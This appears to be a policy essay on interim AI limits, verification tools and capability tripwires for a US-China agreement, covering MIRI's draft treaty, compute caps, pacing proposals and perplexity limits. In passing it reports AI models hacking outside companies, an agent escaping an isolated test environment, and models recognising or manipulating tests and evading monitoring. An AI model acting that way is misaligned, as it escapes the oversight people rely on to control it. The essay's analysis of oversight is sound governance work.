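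An AI agreement would face the same trade-off. Better monitoring and stronger defences protect an honest state without bringing dangerous capabilities closer. Keeping research teams and large clusters ready to resume work protects it too, but its rival would see that it could break the agreement at short notice.

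## Interim limits that can be checked with today's tools

An early agreement depends least on promises when inspectors can already check its limits. Several proposals therefore start with a broad limit, such as a cap on AI chips, and leave more precise rules for later. But a broad limit also stops a lot of harmless work.

Suppose a country has a million AI chips. It uses 600,000 to run finished models for customers, 350,000 for harmless training and 50,000 for a training run that the agreement forbids. If inspectors can confirm only whether a chip is on, they have to require the country to turn off all million, and it loses the use of 19 harmless chips for every chip in the forbidden run. If they can tell training from running finished models, it loses only seven. If they can also tell forbidden training from harmless training, it loses none.

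### How better verification would loosen a limit

The parties can therefore adopt a coarse limit for now and relax it as their tools improve. Amodo describes the work on these tools as a progression toward greater robustness (how well a tool resists cheating) and precision (how finely it separates permitted work from forbidden work). The least robust and least precise of these tools already exist.

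| What inspectors can confirm | Limit they could enforce | State of the tools |
|---|---|---|
| A chip is switched off | A shutdown | Visits and cameras work now |
| Registered chips stay where they are, and nobody is building a large new site | A cap on chips or data centres | Chip counts and satellites work now, except for hidden sites |
| Groups of chips exchange data only slowly | No large training runs, but finished models may run | In development |
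| Which model a group of chips is running | Only approved models, for permitted uses | First pilots |
| What a training run is doing | Some training | Important parts unsolved |

The middle step is to limit the links between chips, as MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* proposes. Large training runs need very fast links, while a finished model can run on a small group of chips. Inspectors would measure only how much data passes and how fast. A network tap usually has to collect the data itself, so limiting the links is simpler and exposes fewer secrets, but it can't show which model the chips are running.

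The next step up is a system like Cankaya's, which could confirm that a data centre runs only approved models and doesn't use them for banned purposes. A participant in the online discussion of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* suggests verifying the use of finished models first and auditing new models after training until inspectors can verify the training itself. That would let companies resume serving customers sooner. But it would also allow some unmonitored training, and the audits would have all the weaknesses of tests that a model may recognise.

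### A halt on large training runs

MIRI's draft agreement puts a coarse limit in treaty form. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody knows how much training would produce it, they set their limits low:

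- **New models:** no training run may exceed 10^24 operations.
- **Existing models:** no further training of a model may exceed 10^23 operations.
- **Smaller runs:** any run above 10^22 operations needs approval and monitoring, and may use only methods on an approved list.

The first limit is below the training compute of many models already in use in 2025. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using such models but could not train new ones with that much compute.

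#### Bringing the chips together

To enforce these limits, the parties would find existing chips, track new ones and allow large groups of chips only at monitored sites. A group is large if it exceeds the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Very few individuals own that many. Chips in separate places count as one group if fast links connect them, so an owner couldn't avoid monitoring by spreading a cluster over several rooms.

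Scher and colleagues argue that an unmonitored group of 16 chips would take too long to complete a forbidden run. That is true for new models, because 16 H100s would need two years to perform 10^24 operations at full theoretical speed and four years at half speed. But at half speed they would reach 10^23 operations in about five months, so a cheat with a copy of a strong existing model could break the limit on further training with hardware that the agreement lets anyone own. The parties could lower the 16-chip limit, but then they would have to monitor many more small owners.

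Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips. They would first determine whether the chips were training models or running finished ones. If inspectors couldn't verify what a chip was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. This rule lets the agreement start before the precise tools exist, because inspectors can already confirm that a chip is off. Meanwhile, the parties would develop tamper-resistant features inside chips, which would allow more uses with fewer inspections.

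Inspectors could start counting chips on the first day, as Scher and Thiergart noted, but the inventory would take months, and a state could hide chips before it was complete.

#### Restricting research

A limit on operations gets weaker as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, then after about two years a legal run of 10^24 operations would match what 10^25 operations could do at the start. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2.

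The draft therefore restricts research into better ways of training general models, with exceptions for specialised uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but think this one is necessary, because without it governments might eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers.

By one estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research. Investigators would interview these people, run whistleblower programmes and gather intelligence. They would also look for unfamiliar methods in the medium-sized runs that the agreement allows, since a new technique would suggest secret research.

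Limits on algorithm research would be the hardest part of the agreement for inspectors to check on the first day. A researcher can think about algorithms anywhere, and a state could keep its discoveries out of monitored runs until it was ready to break the agreement. Interviews would also become less useful as AI took over more of the research.

#### The costs and the main objections

Scher and colleagues acknowledge their agreement's drawbacks. The world would go without beneficial AI that companies would otherwise build. The United States would give up its lead, companies and financial markets would lose money, and inspections might leak secrets. Governments would also gain powers to monitor researchers and centralise computing, which they could misuse. Scher and colleagues accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction intolerable. Someone who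 thinks the chance is far smaller, or that a less drastic policy would reduce it as much, has little reason to accept them.

Scher and colleagues answer the worry about authoritarianism by arguing that, without the agreement, between one and ten people might control a superintelligence. They also suggest defining the new powers narrowly and putting several countries in charge of them. The comparison is fair if superintelligence is near, but it doesn't show that governments would give the powers back if superintelligence turned out to be far away.

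Another objection is that the agreement is too lenient because the chips would still exist, so a state that openly withdrew could quickly restart large training runs. Scher and colleagues think that if the parties destroyed the chips and the factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more, which would leave much more time to respond. Their proposal keeps the chips so that people can go on using AI, and relies on the other parties to act fast if a state withdraws.

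The draft may also have come too late, because it mainly controls training. Scher and colleagues warn that governments would need more invasive controls if developers had already trained models that could do catastrophic harm just by running. They wrote this in 2025, before unreleased models hacked outside companies. If catastrophically dangerous models exist by the time states sign, halting new training won't make those models safe, and inspectors will have to monitor what finished models do from the start of the agreement.

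#### Who could change the limits

Under the draft agreement, an executive council, initially just the United States and China, would have to agree on every new decision. In an emergency, the head of the agreement's technical body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

As algorithms improved, the thresholds would have to be lowered repeatedly. Under these rules, either state could block a lower threshold by refusing to approve it, and the old one would stay in force while protecting less and less. If the thresholds instead fell every year unless both states agreed otherwise, neither state could block a reduction alone. But this would make the agreement harder to sign, because each government would be accepting limits stricter than the ones in the text.

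The halt would last until the dangers that prompted it had passed, possibly for decades. Conditions for ending it might include years of success in alignment research, broad agreement among experts that the methods work, and protection against misuse. None of these conditions is about verification, so better verification tools could allow more uses of chips during the halt but would not end it on their own.

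### A cap on new data centres

Albert Wenger, a venture capitalist, proposed a much simpler limit shortly before Xi's September visit. His blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* (2026) calls for the United States and China to limit how many gigawatts of new data centres they build. He argues that AI systems that improve their successors will need huge amounts of new computing capacity, so even a coarse cap would delay them considerably.

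Wenger models the checks on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. States would declare their largest data centres, as they declare nuclear sites. Inspectors would track processors and memory as they now track nuclear material, and could visit declared sites or demand access at short notice. He expects inspecting data centres to be easier than nuclear inspection, because a gigawatt data centre is visible from space and gives off a lot of heat.

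This is the easiest limit to check on the first day. A gigawatt is a hundred times the 10 megawatts at which satellite detection becomes doubtful, and construction takes long enough for analysts to notice. The nuclear comparison is weaker politically, because the agency mainly inspects countries that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, while here the two leading powers would inspect each other. Wenger says the nuclear regime has held for more than 50 years, but Scher and colleagues point out that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway.

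How long a cap on computing capacity delays a dangerous capability depends on which sources of progress it leaves out. If capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, together they multiply what developers can do by 7.5 each year. If the cap stopped all growth in capacity but algorithms kept improving at the same rate, progress on this combined measure would fall to about 55 percent of its present pace, and a dangerous capability that was two years away would be about 3.7 years away. That would be enough time to finish a three-year verification programme but not a five-year one.

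A cap in gigawatts limits power, though, and newer chips do more computation with the same power. If owners replaced all their chips every year and got 1.6 times as much computation from the same power each time, progress would continue at 78 percent of its present pace, and the capability would arrive after about 2.6 years. No owner could replace everything that quickly, so the true figure would probably lie between the two estimates. Wenger would also allow some new construction, which would shorten the delay, but algorithms might improve more slowly if researchers had fewer chips for experiments. The agreement would delay the capability longer if it limited chips as well as gigawatts.

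Wenger thinks AI companies would also benefit from a joint limit. He says customers are years away from making full use of existing models, so companies are spending more and more to keep up with competitors, and none can stop alone. He thinks a limit would give their revenue time to catch up with their spending. He expects a stock market correction but prefers one now to a worse one later, when more companies have borrowed to build. His argument is plausible for companies that buy chips, but much less convincing for companies that make them, or for builders and lenders who have already committed money to new sites.

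### Getting China to agree

A freeze on new capacity would also preserve the current gaps between countries. American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so China would have a strong reason to refuse. Wenger suggests that countries far behind the leaders could build more, and says China would gain time to develop demand at home. But he doesn't propose a higher cap for China than for the United States.

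In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should aim for a mutual deal and be ready to restrict trade with China to get one.

Trade pressure could create the penalty that an early agreement needs, though it gives neither side anything new to inspect. A government that has already restricted trade can more credibly threaten to do so again if the other side cheats, as long as it lifts the restrictions when the other side complies.

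The last condition may be hard to meet. Many of the Americans who want to slow AI also want to keep controls on chip exports whatever China does. If the controls stay in place after a deal, China gains nothing by signing, but lifting them would give China more chips for inspectors to track. Pressure can also persuade Beijing to build its own chip industry faster, which would weaken the concentrated supply chain that chip tracking depends on.

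An unequal cap might appeal to China more than a threat would. The SALT I agreement let the Soviet Union keep more missile launchers than the United States, partly because the Americans had other advantages. An AI agreement could let China keep building data centres until it reached an agreed share of the American total. This would be just as easy to verify, but American politicians would find it harder to defend.

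### Letting development continue under inspection

A coarse limit is less attractive to people who expect good verification soon, as Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four others do in *AI 2040*. This scenario from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, recommends a course called Plan A. In Plan A, the world delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders.

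According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), AI would still grow rapidly in the early 2030s. In the middle of the decade, developers would stop at models as capable as human geniuses so that researchers could work on alignment. Meanwhile, the United States and China would track 98.5 percent of chips, using audited sites. The verification technology would take one to two years to develop, and the parties would have about ten years before someone could build large amounts of computing power that nobody could track.

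One to two years is much shorter than the five years of serious effort in the report led by Harack, perhaps partly because Plan A concentrates on known sites. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* gives the scenario's estimate that about 99 percent of AI computing is done in large data centres that states could declare. The first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and later equipment would add between 0.1 and 1 percent to the price of a new data centre. Money would therefore hardly be an obstacle, but it doesn't speed up the hostile testing that rivals would need before they trusted the hardware.

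Even on the optimistic schedule, the parties would need another way to reassure each other for the first year or two. They could apply a coarse interim limit to Plan A's inspected sites, such as Wenger's cap or a temporary shutdown of the chips that inspectors can't yet monitor.

Plan A tolerates more hidden chips than MIRI's halt would. If inspectors missed 1.5 percent of today's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips, 300,000 would remain outside the system. A secret project using them would struggle to keep up with Plan A's open projects, but under MIRI's halt it could take the lead. A stricter limit on declared work therefore requires a more complete count of chips.

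Plan A also prepares for the agreement to fail. Each side would hold a switch that could disable data centres the other built after the deal. Alternatively, both would build these data centres in third countries, where the other side could destroy them without attacking a great power. For example, the United States might build in Mongolia and China might build in Canada. Withdrawal would then return both sides to roughly the computing power they had when they signed. This would remove much of the reward for leaving suddenly, but algorithms and finished models would survive. The switches would also be obvious targets for hackers, and each government would have to trust its rival not to use one in an unrelated crisis.

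### Slowing down without international checks

Some restraint does not require a treaty. In September 2026, Amodei proposed a plan with three steps, which could overlap. AI companies would first admit embedded evaluators, then coordinate within democratic countries on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and finally support coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments. Amodei said the second step would need government help because some forms of cooperation between competitors raise legal problems.

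Amodei wants an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Researchers can learn much more about these problems from today's models, so they could use the extra time to find out what makes models misbehave.

The follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), turned this into proposals for American legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, set a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pace the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, in which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.

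Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose its benefits. He wants to keep restricting chip exports to China while seeking an agreement with it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and supports the three export-control bills that Amodei favours. But a plan that protects the American lead offers China permanent second place, which Goldstein and Salib think it would refuse.

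#### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

Anthropic has unilaterally postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety projects. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*, reports that the company will extend the delay if its safety and security work isn't satisfactory by January.

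The other step is an experiment in which Anthropic waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes future models more capable. Parekh (2026), citing a Reuters report, notes in *AI* that this wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require.

The AI Futures Project put these measures into its model of AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model to study when superintelligence would arrive.

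| Measure | Estimated delay to full automation of AI research | Estimated delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting 14 days after each new model | About 2 weeks | 37 days |
| Waiting 60 days after each new model | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

Delaying pretraining has so little effect because research continues in the meantime. Anthropic's staff and its existing models can keep improving algorithms, and the postponed run will benefit from what they find. A waiting period works better because it applies to every new model, so the delays add up. But researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse, so even a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by only about two waiting periods.

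Both analyses rely on the same model, so they aren't independent, and Lifland stresses that the model's results are very uncertain. They also assume that the waiting period applies throughout the period of rapid automation, while Anthropic has promised only an experiment at one company. Still, the basic reasoning seems right. If Amodei needs one to two years, a 60-day wait would provide between a sixth and a third of that time, and a 14-day wait would provide between 5 and 10 percent.

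The delays may have other benefits. Six weeks of work by more than 100 additional people could make Anthropic's models more secure, whether or not superintelligence arrives later. Lifland also values the 14-day wait as practice. A company that has never held back a finished model from its own researchers will find out which rules are unclear and which teams need exceptions.

Critics who want development to stop find this far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the new promises to slowing to 85. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once rapid self-improvement begins. With a 14-day wait for each, the waits would total 84 days.

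Lifland would prefer that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, use the time to negotiate with China, and resume slowly only if Beijing insists on racing. The US lead over its rival limits how long such a pause can last. In 2025, Scher and colleagues guessed that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* nevertheless suggests that domestic regulation may be a good place to start. A government that already monitors its own companies would at least have records and inspectors to offer when international talks became serious.

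For now, METR's staff inside Anthropic may be able to confirm that the company hasn't started pretraining and is observing the 14-day period. The date is easy to check, but it is harder to tell whether someone used the new model for capabilities research, because safety and capabilities work often involve the same experiments. Officials in Beijing can't check either, so they have no reason to slow Chinese companies in return.

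#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, developers of frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking other systems.
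2. A separate internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The accord has no legal requirements or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

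None of the accord's four layers limits how fast a company develops AI, so the accord gains no time directly. It could prevent some accidents. Outsiders can easily see whether a company has appointed an auditor or formed a committee, but it is harder to tell whether the auditor can say anything the company dislikes. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) similarly objects to Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors. Banks take their supervisors seriously because the government can punish them. An AI company that ignored its evaluator might suffer bad publicity, but under the accord it would face no fine and could go on training.

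### Who loses, and what ends each limit

The proposals differ most in who would want to undo them. A limit probably has to hurt someone to have much effect, and if it hurts powerful companies, it needs strong support to survive.

| Proposal | What others can check on the first day | Time it might buy | Who loses most | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | Declared chips, and whether they are on | Years or decades, if it holds | Companies with the largest clusters, most of them American | Both governments judge that AI is safe enough |
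| Wenger's cap | Construction of very large data centres | Perhaps seven months to 1.7 years, if all growth stops | Chipmakers, builders and their lenders | Not specified |
| Goldstein and Salib's trade pressure | Only the trade restrictions themselves | None until it leads to a deal | Exporters and the Chinese firms they supply | A mutual deal |
| AI 2040's Plan A | Declared sites, but not yet what they compute | Until 2040 | Leading laboratories, which would give up their secrets and their lead | The planned transition, or a collapse that disables the newer data centres |
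| Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait | Dates and internal records, for evaluators inside the company | Days to weeks | Anthropic | The company's own decision |
| White House accord | Whether auditors and committees exist | None directly | Nobody very much | Any company can stop complying without a penalty |

A coarse limit can also give the prover a reason to want better verification. Normally the prover benefits from weak tools, because they expose fewer of its secrets and restrict it less. But if its chips have to stay off until inspectors can tell what the chips are doing, the prover loses money with every month of delay. A company with 100,000 idle chips, at $30,000 each, would have $3 billion of equipment losing value. It would have good reason to lend engineers to the verification programme, open its data centres for pilots and accept a network tap that it would otherwise have resisted.

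The same losses would create pressure to declare the tools ready too soon. Negotiators could reduce this danger by agreeing in advance on the tests a tool must pass before a limit loosens. For example, the chips might go back on only after red teams from both countries had tried for six months to run a forbidden job without the taps detecting it, and failed. The parties would have to agree on the tests before either knew which side would gain more from loosening the limit, because the state that benefited from the freeze could otherwise keep finding faults in the tools.

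## Tripwires that trigger agreed restraint

With a tripwire, the parties agree on a restraint in advance but apply it only once a fixed condition is met. This costs much less at first than a cap or a shutdown, which costs money from the day it starts, even if the danger is years away. A tripwire may also suit governments that disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous. Those that think the danger is distant expect to give up nothing for years, while those that think it is close expect the restraint to start in time.

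A complete tripwire has four parts:

- **Measurement:** what inspectors measure, such as the length of task a model can complete.
- **Level:** the result that counts as crossing the line.
- **Decision:** who determines that someone has crossed it.
- **Response:** what each party must then do, and how soon.

For example, two countries could agree to stop all training runs above 10^25 operations within a month if a joint panel confirms that a model can complete half of a fixed set of 100-hour research tasks. If any of the four parts is missing, the tripwire is little more than a warning, because both governments might agree that something alarming had happened and still dispute whether they had to act.

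### What could set off a tripwire

The most common proposals tie tripwires to what models can do. Such a tripwire measures something close to the danger, but a badly chosen test can keep it from going off. Understanding AI, a newsletter, reports that scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 43.9 percent for GPT-3 to 90.2 percent for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93 percent. A tripwire set at 95 percent would never go off, however capable models became.

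Compute is easier for outsiders to check. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which is no longer in force, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. That threshold was based on the assumption that more capable models need larger training runs, but Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* adds that the usual way of counting operations often leaves out distillation and the production of artificial training data. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, according to Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, so a tripwire at that level would have missed them.

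Other proposals would measure how much AI speeds up AI research. This would give earlier warning of a sudden acceleration than testing finished models, but most of the evidence is inside AI companies.

An agreement could also use incidents as triggers for restraint. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused training after the July 2026 hacking incidents, and that OpenAI paused again in September after an agent escaped from an isolated test environment. In each case the company chose when to stop and when to resume. The US-China incident channel doesn't oblige anyone to stop either. An incident is convincing evidence because it has already happened, but that also makes it a poor trigger when the first incident could be catastrophic.

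Finally, restraint could depend on progress in verification. An agreement might forbid larger training runs from the start and allow them only once a named monitoring tool had passed its tests. OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested a similar condition for tools that monitor models, but neither the United States nor China has proposed one for tools that would check the other's compliance.

### If-then commitments

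AI companies adopted tripwires for their own models in 2023 and 2024. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, with safety levels modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, as tianpan.co's *Measuring Agent Capabilities and Anthropic’s RSP* (2025) notes. At the May 2024 Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. Such promises became known as if-then commitments because they require a developer to have certain safeguards if its model gains a certain ability.

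The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one way to test for such an ability. Novices act out the main steps of a biological attack, with and without access to the model, and testers measure how much the model raises the novices' chance of success.

These commitments established the basic form of a tripwire, but each company sets its own condition, judges its own results and can change the rule. The commitments therefore give rival companies little assurance, and they give rival governments even less.

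### Shared warning signs

The proposals of 2026 try to make the conditions common to several companies or countries. Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow who used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, the international body against money laundering, wants the United States and China to negotiate when to brake instead of how fast AI should move. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests five kinds of warning sign:

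- AI does a rapidly growing share of AI research by itself.
- Models make increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate their tests.
- Models move sharply towards dangerous biological or hacking abilities.
- A developer's use of compute rises unusually fast.
- Developers adopt methods that make it much harder for people to see what their systems are doing.

If these signs showed a dangerous capability approaching too fast for safeguards to keep up, the parties would slow or pause specified work before anyone reached it. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating detectable and its consequences bad enough that complying is the better choice.

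The list is sensible because it mixes evidence from tests, hardware and working practices. But it doesn't define thresholds for "rapidly" and "unusually". Computing capacity already grows about 2.5-fold a year, so negotiators would have to decide what counts as an unusual increase, and a government building a new data centre would want a high threshold.

The IFP report on automated AI research proposes a narrower condition. The US government would identify which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and chips to other work, such as running existing models, building applications, or making further automation safer. Even then, AI might improve much faster than it does today.

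Companies would probably accept this response more readily than a pause, because their chips would keep earning money. But a rival would find it harder to check than a pause, because inspectors can't yet confirm what the chips are doing. IFP also hopes that concrete thresholds will help people who disagree about how far automation can go to compromise. Someone who thinks very rapid self-improvement is impossible has little to lose from a rule that applies only if it happens, as long as the threshold rarely gives false alarms.

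Many of IFP's 23 recommendations would help produce the measurements. Companies would share data on how far they had automated their research, and Congress would require them to report incidents and protect whistleblowers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, would write guidelines for managing rapid improvement, with a budget of at least $84 million a year. The government would also use its dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them.

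The Center for American Progress recommends that both countries first agree on a narrow definition of the "genuine security threat" that would require them to slow down. They could widen the definition later. The phrase comes from a post by China's state broadcaster, which wanted the talks to distinguish such threats from "merely technological competition". Even a narrow definition may take time to agree on, because Chinese experts and officials use "loss of control" in many different senses.

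### Perplexity as a yardstick

On 30 November, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for setting these limits while continuing to build smarter AI. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Altman and Brockman would apply limits even to well-behaved AI, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

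Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A model predicts one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. If it gives the correct tokens probabilities of p₁ to p_N, then:

**log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N**

Perplexity is the exponential of this number. If the correct tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, which means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity. Developers also call log-perplexity "pretraining loss", because they measure it after pretraining and before reinforcement learning.

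OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki had made the technical case eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The paper published OpenAI's measurements even though they show competitors where the company stands. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. Under his proposal, developers would agree not to cross a limit until people's ability to monitor AI reached a definite milestone, such as a successor to the current tools that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

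Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. It also gives a number for every model, whereas a test of a dangerous ability may show nothing until the ability appears.

The proposal is still incomplete as a tripwire. According to Constantin, Altman and Brockman's 2026 essay doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. OpenAI's 2023 essay *Governance of superintelligence* left much the same gap. It said that people around the world should decide the bounds for AI democratically, but that the company didn't yet know how to design a process for this.

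#### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) sees three drawbacks to using loss as a limit.

One problem with using loss as a tripwire is that it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904. Yet Faisal reports that they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. A ban on models with a loss below 0.89 would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

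Kaplan also argues that companies could get around the limit with almost no drawback by changing their training so the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. The last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may make models more likely to pursue goals their developers didn't intend. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

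Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but other evidence supports the first objection. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's graph shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov examined 19 reasoning models that anyone can download. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on Epoch AI's index rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52 percent (95 percent range, 35 to 75 percent) as fast as the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall.

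If the same were true of the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. A capability two years away would then take about 3.8 years, long enough to finish a three-year verification programme. At the top of Ivanov's range, though, it would arrive after about 2.7 years, slightly too soon. Companies facing a limit would probably also put more effort into reinforcement learning than they did when Ivanov's models were built.

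Companies can also make perplexity look worse in ways that are hard to police. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z, which makes its perplexity infinite however capable it is. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one, or be unsure whether an unusual training method was a trick. Even without tricks, companies' perplexity figures need adjusting before they can be compared. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word, which lowers its perplexity per token. OpenAI staff replied that this is easy to correct.

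Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing if a reasonable third party judged compliance, since the companies could amend the limit as people found its flaws. That seems right for a first agreement between American companies. The argument is much less convincing for an agreement between governments, because the auditor would need to read the training code and data that each side most wants to hide.

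Kaplan would instead track how capable fully trained models are, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, with embedded auditors checking the figures. These measurements cover more of the danger than perplexity does, but the first two depend on tests that may become too easy for models or that models may recognise as tests.

### How early the line must be

A tripwire has to go off before the danger arrives, because the response takes time. Suppose the measured quantity doubles every *d* months, and *L* months pass between a model crossing the line and the restraint taking effect. The quantity grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) in the meantime, so the parties must set the line no higher than:

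**2^(−L/d) × the dangerous level**

If time horizons double every 3.6 months and the response takes six months, the tripwire has to be set at 31.5 percent of the dangerous level. Six months is not especially slow. If inspectors test every three months, a model can cross the tripwire just after one test and go unnoticed until the next. Analysing the results, reaching a decision and stopping the work might then take a month each.

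| Months until the restraint takes effect | Line if the quantity doubles every 3.6 months | Line if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 91% |
| 3 | 56% | 74% |
| 6 | 31% | 55% |
| 12 | 10% | 30% |

Suppose the danger begins at a time horizon of 400 hours. If the parties needed six months to respond, the tripwire would be at 126 hours. Public models now reach 27 hours, so at the current rate of growth they would cross the tripwire in about eight months and reach the dangerous level in 14. If the parties cut the response time to one month, they could raise the tripwire to 330 hours and allow five more months of development. A government that wants to avoid unnecessary restraint therefore has good reason to prepare its response in advance, for example by giving named officials the authority to stop a training run.

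The calculation depends on the current doubling time, which can change. IFP's report uses seven months, which would put the line at 55 percent, or 221 hours. If the true figure were 3.6 months, models would go from 221 to 400 hours in just over three months, and the restraint would come almost three months late. This mistake is realistic, since Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two years as it had over the previous two. The parties could reduce the risk by agreeing on the formula beforehand and recalculating the line every few months.

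They also have to know roughly where the danger begins, but nobody knows what level of perplexity that is. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

### When the measurement may be wrong

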